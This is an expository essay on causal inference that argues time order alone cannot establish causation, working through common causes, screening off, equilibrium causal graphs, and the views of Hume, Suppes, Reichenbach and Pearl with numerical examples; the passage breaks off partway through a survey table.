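# Why time order does not establish causation: common causes and causal graphs of equilibrium states

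## The two arguments and the terms they use

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what, from experiments or observational data. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and epidemiologists work on it, and most of them use the order of events in time at some point. For example, someone who fell ill on Friday did not catch the illness from a person she first met on Saturday. Because causes come before their effects, some people go further and hold that finding causes amounts to finding time order, so that whichever of two connected variables came first is the cause.

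*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) describes this claim in its introduction and gives two replies. The first is a common-cause argument. Knowing that one variable came before another does not tell us whether the earlier caused the later or a third thing caused both. The paper gives this argument one sentence because it is an old point. The second reply, which the paper was written to develop, is an equilibrium argument. A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, can describe how intervening on some quantities changes the values at which others come to rest, so its variables need not refer to measurements at particular instants.

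### Three claims about causes and time

The view that Mooij and colleagues reject sounds like one idea, but it runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Causes precede their effects.
- If one of two correlated variables comes first, it is the cause of the other.
- Every variable in a causal claim is a dated variable, meaning that it refers to a stated time or set of times.

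Most people who work on causation accept that causes precede effects. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) treats this order as part of the definition of causality. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on backward causation (2008) describes the opposing idea that the usual order is contingent, so an effect might sometimes come before its cause. Huemer and Kovitz (2003), in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous*, propose that all actual causes are simultaneous with their direct effects. Either view, if correct, would be a problem for inferring causes from time order. But the two replies of 2013 don't depend on either view, so it is simplest to grant that causes come first and ask how much follows from that.

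Suppose that events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, such a correlation suggests that A causes B, that B causes A, or that the two have a common cause. If A came first, B did not cause A. Two explanations remain, and A comes before B in both, so their order in time cannot distinguish between them.

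Inferring that A caused B from the fact that A came first requires the further premise that coming first is enough. This mistake is traditionally called *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with a government that drops its gasoline tax in the second quarter and takes credit when unemployment falls in the fourth, although new machinery or foreign demand may have caused the fall. A single sequence like that is weak evidence anyway. The common-cause argument is stronger than this example suggests, because it applies equally when the sequence repeats a thousand times and the correlation is beyond doubt.

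People who build causal methods for time series know that time order does not establish causation. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (2025) assumes that causes precede effects, which rules out arrows from later to earlier variables and leaves fewer graphs to search. It separately assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no common cause is missing from the data. This second assumption would be unnecessary if time order were enough to establish causation.

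The equilibrium argument is compatible with all this. Its claim is that some causal variables have no date, and on this opinion is divided. Reisach and colleagues say that undated equilibrium variables predominate in the literature on causal graphs, but they think this is a mistake, because in their view any measurement belongs to some time and the arrows depend on which time it is. They also point out that a date can cover a stretch of time. "Smoking", in the debate over lung cancer, refers to a pattern of behaviour over a period. So even if a variable refers to no single moment, which is the literal meaning of the sentence from 2013, it may still have a place in time.

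### Variables, graphs and interventions

A variable is anything that can take different values. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the knob can be set to 0 (off), 1, 2 or 3 (high), the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise, and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The knob controls the gas level, which affects the flame, so a graph that omits the gas level has an arrow straight from knob to flame.

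The graph says which variables matter to which others, but not how much. For that one needs structural equations, each of which gives a variable as a function of its direct causes. For the grill they are:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

These structural equations look like ordinary algebra, but each has a direction. The variable on the left responds to those on the right. With the igniter at 1, the second equation makes the flame equal to the gas level, and although algebra would allow the two sides to be swapped, a structural equation does not. The equation is also supposed to keep holding when somebody interferes with other parts of the system.

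An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and disturbs other variables only through that one. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to the value x. If the knob is at 3, the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the meat comes out well done. If an intervention then sets the flame to 1, Flame = 1 replaces the equation for the flame, and the other equations stay the same. The meat now comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrows out of it.

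Real grills are less reliable than this, so the equations usually include a noise term for everything the model omits. A structural causal model is a full set of structural equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution for the noise. This definition does not include time. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) remarks that such models typically do not represent time explicitly and emphasise steady-state relations. A modeller can add time, for instance by making the state at one moment a cause of the state at the next.

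### Observing a variable and setting it

A graph with one arrow, from knob to flame, is enough to show the difference between seeing that a variable has some value and giving it that value. Suppose the knob is on half the time. When it is on, the burner lights nine times in ten, and when it is off, there is never a flame. Out of 100 occasions, the knob is on in 50, and 45 of those have a flame. The remaining 55 occasions have no flame, and the knob is on in 5 of them.

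| Probability | After observing | After setting |
|---|---|---|
| of a flame, given that the knob is on | 90% | 90% |
| that the knob is on, given a flame | 100% | 50% |
| that the knob is on, given no flame | 5/55, about 9% | 50% |

Someone who sees a flame can conclude that the knob is on. Someone who makes a flame by pouring kerosene over the grill and lighting it with a match learns nothing about the knob, which is still on half the time. Dousing the burner is equally uninformative. Observing an effect gives information about its cause, but intervening on the effect does not, because the effect no longer depends on that cause. Turning the knob on, however, raises the chance of a flame from zero to 90%.

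The arrow represents this asymmetry, which we calculated without using the times of the events. In the actual grill, the knob turns before the flame appears, so timing the events and intervening with kerosene would indicate the same direction. The two methods may disagree once there is a third variable. The entries in the first row of the table are equal only because nothing else influences both the knob and the flame.

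### Common causes, screening off and two assumptions

A common cause is a variable that influences two others and so can make them correlated when neither affects the other. The 1999 version of the entry on Reichenbach's principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together, which suggests a common source. Since they erupt together, their timing gives no reason to call either one the cause. If the channel to one geyser were longer, so that it always erupted a minute late, the other would always erupt first, but the causal relations would be the same. A better-known example is a barometer, which falls before a storm but doesn't cause it.

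In an example from the entry on causal models, Cheryl unknowingly has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. The chance of a migraine is therefore about 65% on days with a banana and 12% on days without. Suppose she eats on her way to work and her migraines start in the afternoon. The banana then comes before the migraine and predicts it well, so anyone who judged by time order would tell her to stop eating bananas. But if she intervenes and eats a banana regardless of her potassium level, the chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, the same as if she makes herself abstain.

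In this story every cause precedes its effects, since the deficiency comes before both the banana and the migraine. The example is consistent with the principle that causes come first, but it counts against inferring that one event caused another because it came first.

Screening off reveals a common cause if someone can measure it. C screens off A from B when A and B are independent given the value of C. On days when Cheryl is deficient, her chance of a migraine is 90% whether or not she eats a banana, and on other days it is 10% either way. The causal Markov condition extends this to whole graphs. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, provided the graph leaves out no common causes. Randomised trials depend on the condition. If a coin decides who takes a drug, the coin replaces all the usual causes of taking it, so any remaining correlation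 between the drug and recovery has to come from an effect of the drug.

The condition can fail when the variables are too crude. If the exact potassium level matters but Cheryl's doctor records only "low" or "normal", bananas and migraines may still be correlated within each group. It would be easy to mistake this correlation for an effect of the earlier event on the later one.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data show no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. A good thermostat violates it. Cold weather chills a house through its walls but also makes the furnace run harder. If the two effects cancel, the indoor temperature is uncorrelated with the weather even though the weather affects it. For linear models, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so values picked at random would practically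 never violate it. This result is less reassuring for thermostats, because people design them to produce the cancellation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological rule rather than a truth about what causation is.

### Equilibrium

A system is at equilibrium when its quantities no longer change or, if it is noisy, when their distribution no longer changes. Suppose a room has a radiator with a dial but no thermostat, it is 5°C outside, and each step on the dial raises the room's resting temperature by 5°C. With the dial at 3, the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the radiator supplies it, and then stays at 20°C. The structural equation is resting temperature = 5 + 5 × dial.

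This equation gives the effects of sustained interventions, which hold a variable at one value indefinitely. If the dial stays at 2, the room will settle at 15°C. A momentary intervention, such as running a fan heater for five minutes, changes the temperature once, and the room then drifts back to its previous temperature. Mooij and colleagues define interventions as sustained, starting at time zero and keeping the same value forever. An equilibrium graph is a causal graph whose variables are equilibrium values and whose arrows describe responses to sustained interventions. Mooij and colleagues derive such graphs from the differential equations that govern the system.

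If someone turns a thermostat dial at nine o'clock and reads the thermometer at ten, the ordinary rule that causes come before their effects holds between the two events. But the arrow from dial to resting temperature connects the position at which the dial stays with the temperature at which the room stays, and both hold all afternoon. Mooij and colleagues argue that this level of description loses the original time structure, including the time the room took to warm up, while the causal graph and the structural equations may still be well defined. This differs from the simultaneous causation of Huemer and Kovitz, who put cause and direct effect at the same moment, because an equilibrium value, as the 2013 argument understands it, belongs to no particular moment.

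Their own example is a stronger challenge to time order than the radiator. They take a row of masses joined by springs, with the two ends fixed and friction to damp the motion. Pinning one mass away from its resting position changes where its neighbours come to rest, and pinning a neighbour changes where the first mass comes to rest. The equilibrium graph therefore has arrows in both directions between them. Time order cannot account for both arrows, because two dated events cannot each come before the other.

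The argument applies only to systems that settle into an equilibrium. In the standard model of rabbits and wolves, which Mooij and colleagues also discuss, the two populations rise and fall around an equilibrium without converging to it, so the undisturbed system never settles at values that a graph could describe.

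## The case for judging causes by time order

The best-known defenders of time order all held that a cause must come before its effect and must also meet some further condition, such as making the effect more probable. Time order then determines which of two connected events is the cause. This view is much better than *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, which treats coming first as enough, and under certain assumptions it provably leads to the right causal graph.

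### Time order in accounts of causation

David Hume, in *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), looks for the relations that hold between every cause and its effect. He finds that the two are contiguous, so distant things affect each other only through a chain of intermediate causes, and that the cause comes first. He calls priority in time "essential", though he admits that some people dispute it. Of these two relations, only priority distinguishes cause from effect, because if a match touches a piece of paper, the paper also touches the match. But Hume denies that contiguity and priority are enough for causation, since an object can be "contiguous and prior to another, without being consider'd as its cause". Causation also requires a necessary connection, which he thinks matters far more.

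Sewall Wright, the American geneticist whose path coefficients were the forerunner of causal graphs, used time order to limit which diagrams of causal arrows were worth considering. The remaining diagrams still had to be checked against data. Reisach and colleagues quote his 1934 rule that "only such paths are tried which are appropriate in direction in time". Three years earlier, in *Statistical Methods in Biology*, he had argued that genes affect an organism's characteristics but not the reverse, and that most environmental influences are also one-way. A statistical treatment that ignored sequence would therefore leave out the part that interests biologists most.

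The usual reference in medicine is the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's lecture *The Environment and Disease* (1965), which lists nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The fourth is temporality, or "which is the cart and which the horse?" A particular diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat. Workers in an occupation may catch tuberculosis on the job, or people who already have it may choose that kind of work. Hill thought the problem especially relevant to diseases that develop slowly, because they can affect behaviour long before diagnosis.

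Hill added that none of his nine points was a *sine qua non*. Later epidemiologists have been stricter about temporality, which *A case-study in the clinical epidemiology of psoriatic arthritis* (2011) calls "indisputably" necessary. The two positions are compatible if Hill was talking about evidence. A doctor can have good grounds for blaming an exposure before anyone has established the dates, even if the exposure must have come first to be the cause.

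The philosopher Patrick Suppes put the view into a formula in 1970. As *Causality and probability* explains, he treated events as happening at particular instants and defined a *prima facie* cause, meaning something that looks like a cause at first sight. An event B at time t′ is a prima facie cause of an event A at time t if and only if:

- t′ < t
- P(B) > 0
- P(A | B) > P(A)

So B comes earlier, has some chance of happening, and raises the probability of A. The definition needs the time condition because raising probability is symmetric. P(A | B) > P(A) and P(B | A) > P(B) both mean that A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent. In the grill example, the knob being on and the flame each raise the other's probability, and only the time condition stops the flame from counting as a cause of the knob's position.

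Suppes called these causes prima facie because some of them turn out to be spurious, when a still earlier event screens them off. He also discussed a case in which a real cause seems not to fit the definition. A golfer of moderate skill hits a tree branch, and the ball bounces off it into the hole. Hitting the branch caused the birdie but surely made it less probable. Suppes replied that the probabilities should take account of background facts, such as the angle at which the ball came off the branch. Whether or not this reply is satisfactory, the case raises a difficulty for using probability to define causes and does not affect the condition on time.

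### From a time order to a causal graph

Ruling out arrows from later variables to earlier ones greatly reduces the number of possible causal graphs. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, but only 8 fit a given time order, since each of the three pairs has either an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one or no arrow. With five variables, the number falls from 29,281 to 1,024.

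Time order also rules out cycles, provided that each variable belongs to a single moment. Headaches lead people to take aspirin and aspirin relieves headaches, but a headache at nine, an aspirin at ten and a milder headache at eleven form a chain. Reisach and colleagues point out that a cycle between two variables requires at least one of them to cover several times. Papineau (2021) says in *The Causal Structure of Reality* that if happiness and health seem to cause each other, we should switch to health and happiness at successive times. The same approach would work for the masses and springs of Mooij and colleagues if someone recorded their positions from moment to moment, but it would replace the equilibrium graph with a different one.

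Which of the remaining arrows are present is a question for the data. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that, under certain assumptions, the time order and the probabilities together determine a single graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the assumptions as follows:

- Only earlier variables can cause later ones.
- Every combination of values has a positive probability.
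- No common causes are missing from the set of variables.
- The causal Markov condition holds, and so does minimality, which means that the Markov condition would fail if someone removed any arrow from the true graph.

One can construct the graph by going through the variables in order and giving each one the smallest set of predecessors that screens it off from its other predecessors. This works because a variable's direct causes must be among its predecessors. The Markov condition implies that the direct causes screen the variable off from its other predecessors, and minimality implies that each direct cause still makes a difference given the others.

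Suppose someone records for 1,000 days whether it rained before dawn, whether the pavement outside a shop was wet at eight, and whether anyone slipped there at nine. It rained on half the days. Sometimes the pavement had dried by eight, and sometimes it was wet because a cleaner had hosed it down.

| | Days | Days on which someone slipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet pavement | 450 | 90 | 20% |
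| Rain, dry pavement | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| No rain, wet pavement | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No rain, dry pavement | 450 | 9 | 2% |

Rain comes first, so it gets no incoming arrows. The pavement was wet on 90% of days with rain and 10% of days without, so it gets an arrow from rain. Slipping comes after both and is not independent of them, since someone slipped on 18.2% of rainy days and 3.8% of others. Rain does not screen off the pavement, because on rainy days people slipped ten times as often when the pavement was wet as when it was dry. But the pavement does screen off rain, because someone slipped on 20% of days with wet pavement and 2% of days with dry pavement, whether or not it had rained. So slipping gets one arrow, from the pavement, and the graph is rain → wet pavement → slipping.

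Without the times, the same figures would fit two other graphs equally well. One is the reverse chain, in which slipping makes the pavement wet and the wet pavement makes it rain. The other has the wet pavement as a common cause of rain and slipping. All three graphs imply that rain and slipping are correlated but become independent given the state of the pavement, so no amount of data of this kind could decide between them, whereas the time order does.

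Someone has to choose the order of the variables before running the procedure. The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* illustrates this with rain, a sprinkler and ground that may be wet and slippery. If "wet" comes first and "rain" last, the procedure can never draw an arrow from rain to wet, whatever the data, because it draws arrows only from variables already considered. A different order produces a different graph, and only some of these graphs make sense as causal claims.

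Knowing the time order also lets us assume only minimality, which is a weaker assumption than faithfulness. In the thermostat example, suppose someone records the weather at noon, the furnace's output at one and the indoor temperature at two. Since weather and indoor temperature are uncorrelated, a method that relies on faithfulness would conclude that the weather has no effect on indoor temperature, and would draw an arrow from the indoor temperature at two to the furnace at one. The time-ordered procedure correctly draws arrows to the indoor temperature from both the furnace and the weather, because among days with the same furnace output, colder weather goes with a colder house.

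This works only if the furnace's output varies somewhat for a given kind of weather, which is why the theorem requires every combination of values to have a positive probability. If the pavement in the earlier example had been wet exactly when it rained, rain would have screened off the pavement from slipping just as well as the pavement screened off rain, leaving two smallest sets and no way to choose between them.

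### Time order in place of interventions

James Woodward's interventionist account, the most influential recent philosophical account of causation, does not mention time. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Stern (2021), in *Causal concepts and temporal ordering*, argues that if causes come before their effects, we can work out what causes what from temporal and probabilistic information, without considering the outcomes of interventions.

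His test for whether X makes an overall difference to Y is to hold fixed everything that happened before X and see whether X and Y are still correlated. If a common cause produced the correlation, it acted on X from earlier in time, so holding the past fixed removes its contribution. Any remaining correlation is due to the influence of X on Y. The test for whether X affects Y directly is to hold fixed everything before Y except X.

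The two tests can give different answers. In a well-known example, birth control pills promote thrombosis but prevent pregnancy, which also promotes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill makes no overall difference to the risk. But among women who do not become pregnant, those on the pill have more thrombosis, which shows that the pill affects it directly. Woodward distinguishes these two senses of "cause" using interventions, and Stern recovers the distinction from time order and correlations.

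This is useful when nobody can intervene. For example, an experiment to test whether losing a spouse shortens people's lives would involve killing the spouses. But the argument's assumptions are demanding. Besides the Markov condition, minimality and positive probabilities, it requires that the variables include every common cause that could confound the result. A randomised experiment does not require this, which Stern accepts is an important advantage of interventions. The argument also has a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the complete past would then fix the value of X, leaving no variation in X with which anything could be correlated.

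Finally, the variables need a definite order in time. Stern remarks that variables like income and intelligence often don't refer to any particular time, and that his analyses yield no conclusion when no one can work out the variables' order. More frequent measurement does not always solve this. *Causality and probability* describes the economist Kevin Hoover's objection to a proposal to sample economic data at finer intervals until causes and effects appear at different times. National output is normally measured quarterly or annually. Measured hourly, it would collapse every night and grow astronomically every morning, and Hoover calls such fluctuations economically meaningless.

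### Simultaneous and backward causes

The main argument for simultaneous causation is that a complete cause would produce its effect immediately. If an explosion happened at one minute past noon, something it needed must have been missing at noon, so its cause was not yet complete. Hume accepts a maxim of this kind but rejects simultaneity. He argues that if any cause could be simultaneous with its effect, all of them would be. Every chain of causes would then be over in an instant, and there would be no succession of events and no time.

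Palmer (2023), in *Hume on the Temporal Priority of Cause Over Effect*, reviews attempts to make sense of this argument, which commentators have mostly dismissed as confused. It is unclear why one possible simultaneous cause would show that all causes are simultaneous, and the maxim seems to rule out the gap between cause and effect that Hume wants to defend. Ryan addresses the first problem by supposing that all causes have the same metaphysical standing, so that whatever is possible for one is possible for the rest. Costa addresses the second by supposing that time consists of separate instants, so that a cause could occupy the instant just before its effect, with nothing in between. Palmer thinks this view of time needs more defense, and anyone who believes time is infinitely divisible will reject it. Hume tells readers who find the argument unconvincing that the matter "is of no great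 importance".

He may be right for the purpose of finding causes. In Newton's second law, a force and the acceleration it produces are simultaneous, and this kind of example favours Huemer and Kovitz. But acceleration takes time to change an object's position. If someone pushes a car at noon, the push comes before the car's position at a minute past noon, even if the push and the acceleration were simultaneous. So simultaneous causation, if it exists, would make time order unusable only for variables measured at the same moment.

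Backward causation would be a more serious exception. The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a tribe whose young men travel for two days to a lion hunt, hunt for two days and take two days to return. The chief dances on all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt ends on the fourth. Suppose the men have nearly always been brave when he danced to the end and cowardly when he stopped early. The usual objection is that someone could bring the chief news of the hunt on the fourth day and ask him to do the opposite of what the pattern predicts. If he can, the correlation breaks down, and if he cannot, it looks as if the hunt is controlling the dance. This objection has no force where nobody can learn about the earlier event in time to interfere. Huw Price argues that quantum mechanics contains such cases, and that influences running backward in time explain certain correlations between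 distant particles. His view is controversial, and it gives no reason to expect backward causation in everyday cases, such as a migraine causing someone to have eaten bananas that morning.

### Why causes come first

Hume makes time order part of the definition of causation. Some other feature might instead distinguish causes from effects, and causes might just happen to come first. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), went further and tried to define the direction of time in terms of causes and probabilities. Hume's definition would be circular if time's direction depended on causation in this way.

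Reichenbach's definition builds on his common cause principle. When C screens off A from B and makes each of them more probable, he calls this a conjunctive fork. A common effect of A and B might satisfy the same conditions. But Reichenbach held that a common effect could not correlate A and B by itself, because that would mean explaining earlier events by later ones. So if C forms a fork with A and B, and no event on the other side of them in time also meets the conditions, C must be earlier than A and B.

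Glymour's *As Time Goes By* concludes that Reichenbach's approach does not work. Reichenbach thought that two causes would usually be independent given their common effect, even when they were independent to begin with. Suppose two independent coins both affect the chance that a bell rings. If the coins were still independent once we knew whether the bell rang, the first coin could be informative about the second only through the bell. Since the first coin affects the chance that the bell rings, and the bell is correlated with the second coin, the first coin would have to be informative about the second, which contradicts their independence. Glymour proves that Reichenbach's conditions cannot all be satisfied for variables with two values.

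Independent causes become correlated given their effect. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two independent, fair coins lands heads. Once we hear the bell, each coin has a two-thirds chance of being heads, and if we then learn that one landed tails, the other must be heads. If the bell is also correlated with each coin, the only graph without cycles or missing common causes that fits this pattern has an arrow from each coin to the bell. Glymour therefore says that common effects, not common causes, can reveal a causal order. The philosopher Hartry Field has suggested using such patterns to order almost all events, though some connections would get no direction.

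Papineau looks for the asymmetry between cause and effect in the equations that underlie correlations. Suppose that a plant's height is the sum of its water and its sunlight, each of which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. We can rearrange this equation as water = height − sunlight, but height and sunlight are not independent, because a plant with sunlight has a height of 1 or 2 and a plant without it has a height of 0 or 1. Only the original equation has independent inputs. In Papineau's view, this independence makes water a cause of height, so his account gives the direction of causation without referring to time.

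He then observes that the independent inputs always come earlier than the variables that depend on them. This is a fact about the world, and he suggests that it arises from quantum mechanics, where the apparent collapse of a system into one of several possible states happens in only one direction in time. That suggestion is speculative, but the rest of his account does not depend on where the independence comes from. It would explain why time order is such a good guide to causes without making time order part of the meaning of "cause".

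Statisticians use independence in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2006 result for linear equations with independent noise. If at most one noise term has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the probabilities determine the whole graph, including which of two variables is the cause, without any information about time order. If all the noise is Gaussian, both directions fit a pair of variables equally well, but a researcher who has ruled out common causes can still use time order to choose between them.

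## How a common cause can make an earlier event look like a cause

A barometer falls before a storm. Using made-up probabilities, we can calculate how well the fall predicts storms and what would happen if someone forced the barometer down. We can also check whether we could determine from records of barometer readings and storms, with exact times, that the fall does not cause storms.

### Two graphs for the same records

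Suppose the air pressure falls on 30% of mornings, and call this event C. The barometer then falls (A) with probability 0.9. On other mornings it falls anyway with probability 0.1, because it is not very reliable. A storm follows in the afternoon (B) with probability 0.8 if the pressure fell and 0.1 if it did not. Neither the barometer nor the storm affects the other, so they are independent given the pressure. Over 1,000 days we should expect the following:

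| | Days | Days with a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls, barometer falls | 270 | 216 | 80% |
| Pressure falls, barometer does not | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Pressure does not fall, barometer does | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Neither falls | 630 | 63 | 10% |

Someone who sees only the barometer has to add rows together. The barometer falls on 340 days, and 223 of those have a storm, so P(B | A) = 223/340 = 0.656. It does not fall on 660 days, and 87 of those have a storm, so P(B | not A) = 87/660 = 0.132. A storm is about five times as likely after the barometer falls, because the pressure fell on 79% of the days when the barometer fell and on 5% of the others.

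Now suppose someone pushes the needle down every morning. In the graph, C has arrows to A and B, so the probability of any combination of the three is P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule for interventions, which is to replace the factor for the variable that someone sets and leave the other factors alone. Here P(A | C) becomes 1, and

P(B | do(A)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

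This is how often storms happen anyway, and the answer is the same if someone stops the needle from falling.

If nobody recorded the pressure, a graph with only an arrow from A to B fits the records perfectly. The barometer falls with probability 0.34, and a storm follows with probability 0.656 if it fell and 0.132 if it did not. Since nothing in this graph influences the barometer, setting it would give the same storm probabilities as observing it.

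| | Pressure causes both | Barometer causes storms |
|---|---|---|
| Which comes first | Barometer | Barometer |
| P(B \| A) | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| P(B \| not A) | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| P(B \| do(A)) | 0.31 | 0.656 |
| P(B \| do(not A)) | 0.31 | 0.132 |

Anyone who believed the second graph would expect jamming the needle to prevent more than half of all storms. More days of the same records or more precise times would not correct the mistake. Hourly readings might not help either, since a hidden variable can drive two whole time series.

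A third graph is also possible, in which the pressure affects both variables and the barometer has some effect of its own. If someone had forced the barometer down every day, nothing would have changed on the 340 days when it fell anyway, so those days would still have had 223 storms. We can't tell from the records what a forced fall would have done on the other 660 days, so those days could have had anywhere from 0 to 660 storms. P(B | do(A)) is therefore between 0.223 and 0.883. By the same reasoning, P(B | do(not A)), the probability of a storm if the barometer is held up, is between 0.087 and 0.427. The records are therefore consistent with either a positive or a negative effect. Compared with holding the barometer up, forcing it down could make storms anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to about 80 points more likely.

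### Reichenbach's principle and spurious causes

Reichenbach's common cause principle applies when A and B are positively correlated, meaning that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), and neither causes the other. According to the principle, there is then an earlier common cause C that satisfies four conditions:

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
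- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

In words, both C and its absence screen off A from B, and C makes each of them more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these conditions entail the correlation. With a little algebra we can also get its size:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)].

For the barometer this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1176, which matches 0.223 − 0.34 × 0.31. The formula does not include the times of A and B, so the correlation would be the same if every storm arrived three hours later.

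According to the encyclopedia's older entry, Reichenbach stated his principle for simultaneous events. If causes always come before their effects, neither of two simultaneous events can cause the other, so a correlation between them points directly to a common cause. When one event comes first, the correlation is harder to interpret because the earlier event might have caused the later one.

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, defines a prima facie cause A of an event B as spurious if and only if there is a partition of events earlier than A (a set of alternatives of which exactly one occurs) such that P(B | A and E) = P(B | E) for every alternative E in the partition.

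If the air pressure fell, the chance of a storm is 80%, and if it did not, the chance is 10%. Once we know whether the pressure fell, the barometer reading does not change these chances, so the barometer's fall is a spurious cause of the storm.

The alternatives have to be earlier than A because a later event that screens off A may be a step by which A causes B. In the earlier example, the wet pavement screened off rain from slipping, but the rain still caused people to slip. Suppes discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where male applicants were more likely to get in than female applicants, but most departments, taken separately, showed a very weak bias in favour of women. Women had applied in large numbers to departments that rejected most applicants. An applicant's choice of department screens off much of the association between sex and admission, but it comes after the applicant's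 sex, so it cannot make sex a spurious cause in Suppes's sense. Time order helps here because probabilities alone would not distinguish a common cause from an intermediate step.

### Screening-off events that nobody measured

Under Suppes's definition, an apparent cause is genuine if no earlier event screens it off from the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* requires that there be "no further event" of this kind. A researcher can look for such an event, but only among those on record. If the weather station has no record of the pressure, the barometer passes every test that the staff can carry out but is still a spurious cause.

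An inaccurate record is only partly useful. Suppose the station has a second barometer that someone reads an hour earlier, and it is exactly as unreliable as the first. It does not affect storms either, but it is a fair indication of the pressure, so a researcher might try holding it fixed:

| | Storm, if first barometer fell | Storm, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Second barometer fell | 78% | 31% |
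| Second barometer did not fall | 31% | 10% |

The first barometer still looks like a cause in both rows. If we weight the rows by how often each occurs, its average apparent effect is about 30 percentage points. It was 52 points before we adjusted for the second barometer, and the true effect is zero. Epidemiologists call the distortion from a common cause "confounding", and what remains after an imperfect adjustment "residual confounding".

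The opposite problem is that someone who searches hard enough will always find a screening-off event. Suppes admits that once the data are in, anyone can define artificial events that make any prima facie cause spurious, as long as the probabilities are neither zero nor one. For example, one could list the dates of all of last year's storms. Whether a day's date is on the list was fixed before the barometer moved, and it screens off the barometer completely, since every listed day had a storm and no other day did. But the list would not help predict next year's storms. Suppes rules out such lists by defining genuine causes relative to a given set of concepts. Whether a cause counts as genuine then depends on which concepts the researcher started with, and knowing when the events happened does not help the researcher choose them.

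### What can settle the matter

The most direct way to test whether the barometer affects storms is to set its reading at random. If someone tosses a coin each morning and forces the barometer down on heads and holds it up on tails, air pressure no longer influences the reading. Storms will follow on about 31% of days in both groups. The method works even if the experimenter doesn't know about air pressure, but it requires that the intervention can affect storms only through the barometer. Lowering the reading by pumping air out of the whole valley would not be a fair test, because it would also change the air pressure.

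Without an experiment, one can measure the common cause and adjust for it. This means calculating the chance of a storm separately for each state of the pressure and then averaging, using how often each state occurs overall:

P(B | do(A)) = P(C) × P(B | A and C) + P(not C) × P(B | A and not C) = 0.31.

The adjustment and P(B | A) use different weights. Pressure is falling on most days when the barometer falls, so P(B | A) gives falling pressure a weight of 0.79, while the adjustment gives it 0.3.

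Judea Pearl's back-door criterion describes which variables are suitable to adjust for. None of them may be an effect of A, and together they must block every path between A and B that ends with an arrow into A. Events before A meet the first condition, because effects come later than causes, but adjusting for all of them can still mislead. Take the two fair coins from the previous section, with a bell that rings at nine if at least one of them lands heads. A lamp lights at ten if the first coin landed heads, and a buzzer sounds at eleven if the second did. The lamp and the buzzer are independent, and neither affects the other. But on days when the bell rang, the buzzer sounds half the time if the lamp is lit and every time if it is not. A researcher who had not seen the coins and adjusted for the bell because it came first would conclude that the lamp suppresses the buzzer. The researcher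 would already have to know something about the causal graph to recognize that the bell is unsuitable.

Adjustment also assumes that a common cause, once known, screens off its effects from each other. Nancy Cartwright's imaginary factory is a possible exception. It runs a process that produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Once the process has started, the probability of getting both is 0.8, but it would be 0.64 if they were independent, so the start of the process does not screen them off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Glymour's reply that no such factory exists. If one did, and the pollutant came out first, the pollutant would still look like a cause of the chemical even after adjusting for a perfect record of when the process started.

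### Orienting arrows without dates

A third option is to look at which variables are independent of which. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* describes an old conventional wisdom in philosophy that, without an experiment, nobody could infer causal direction from data unless they knew which event had happened first. It then uses an invented survey of 422,742 people to show that this is wrong. The survey asks whether people are overweight, whether they exercised at least twice in the past week, and whether they looked at Reddit in the past three days, but it contains no information about which came first.

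| | Share |
|---|---|
| Overweight people who exercise | 19% |
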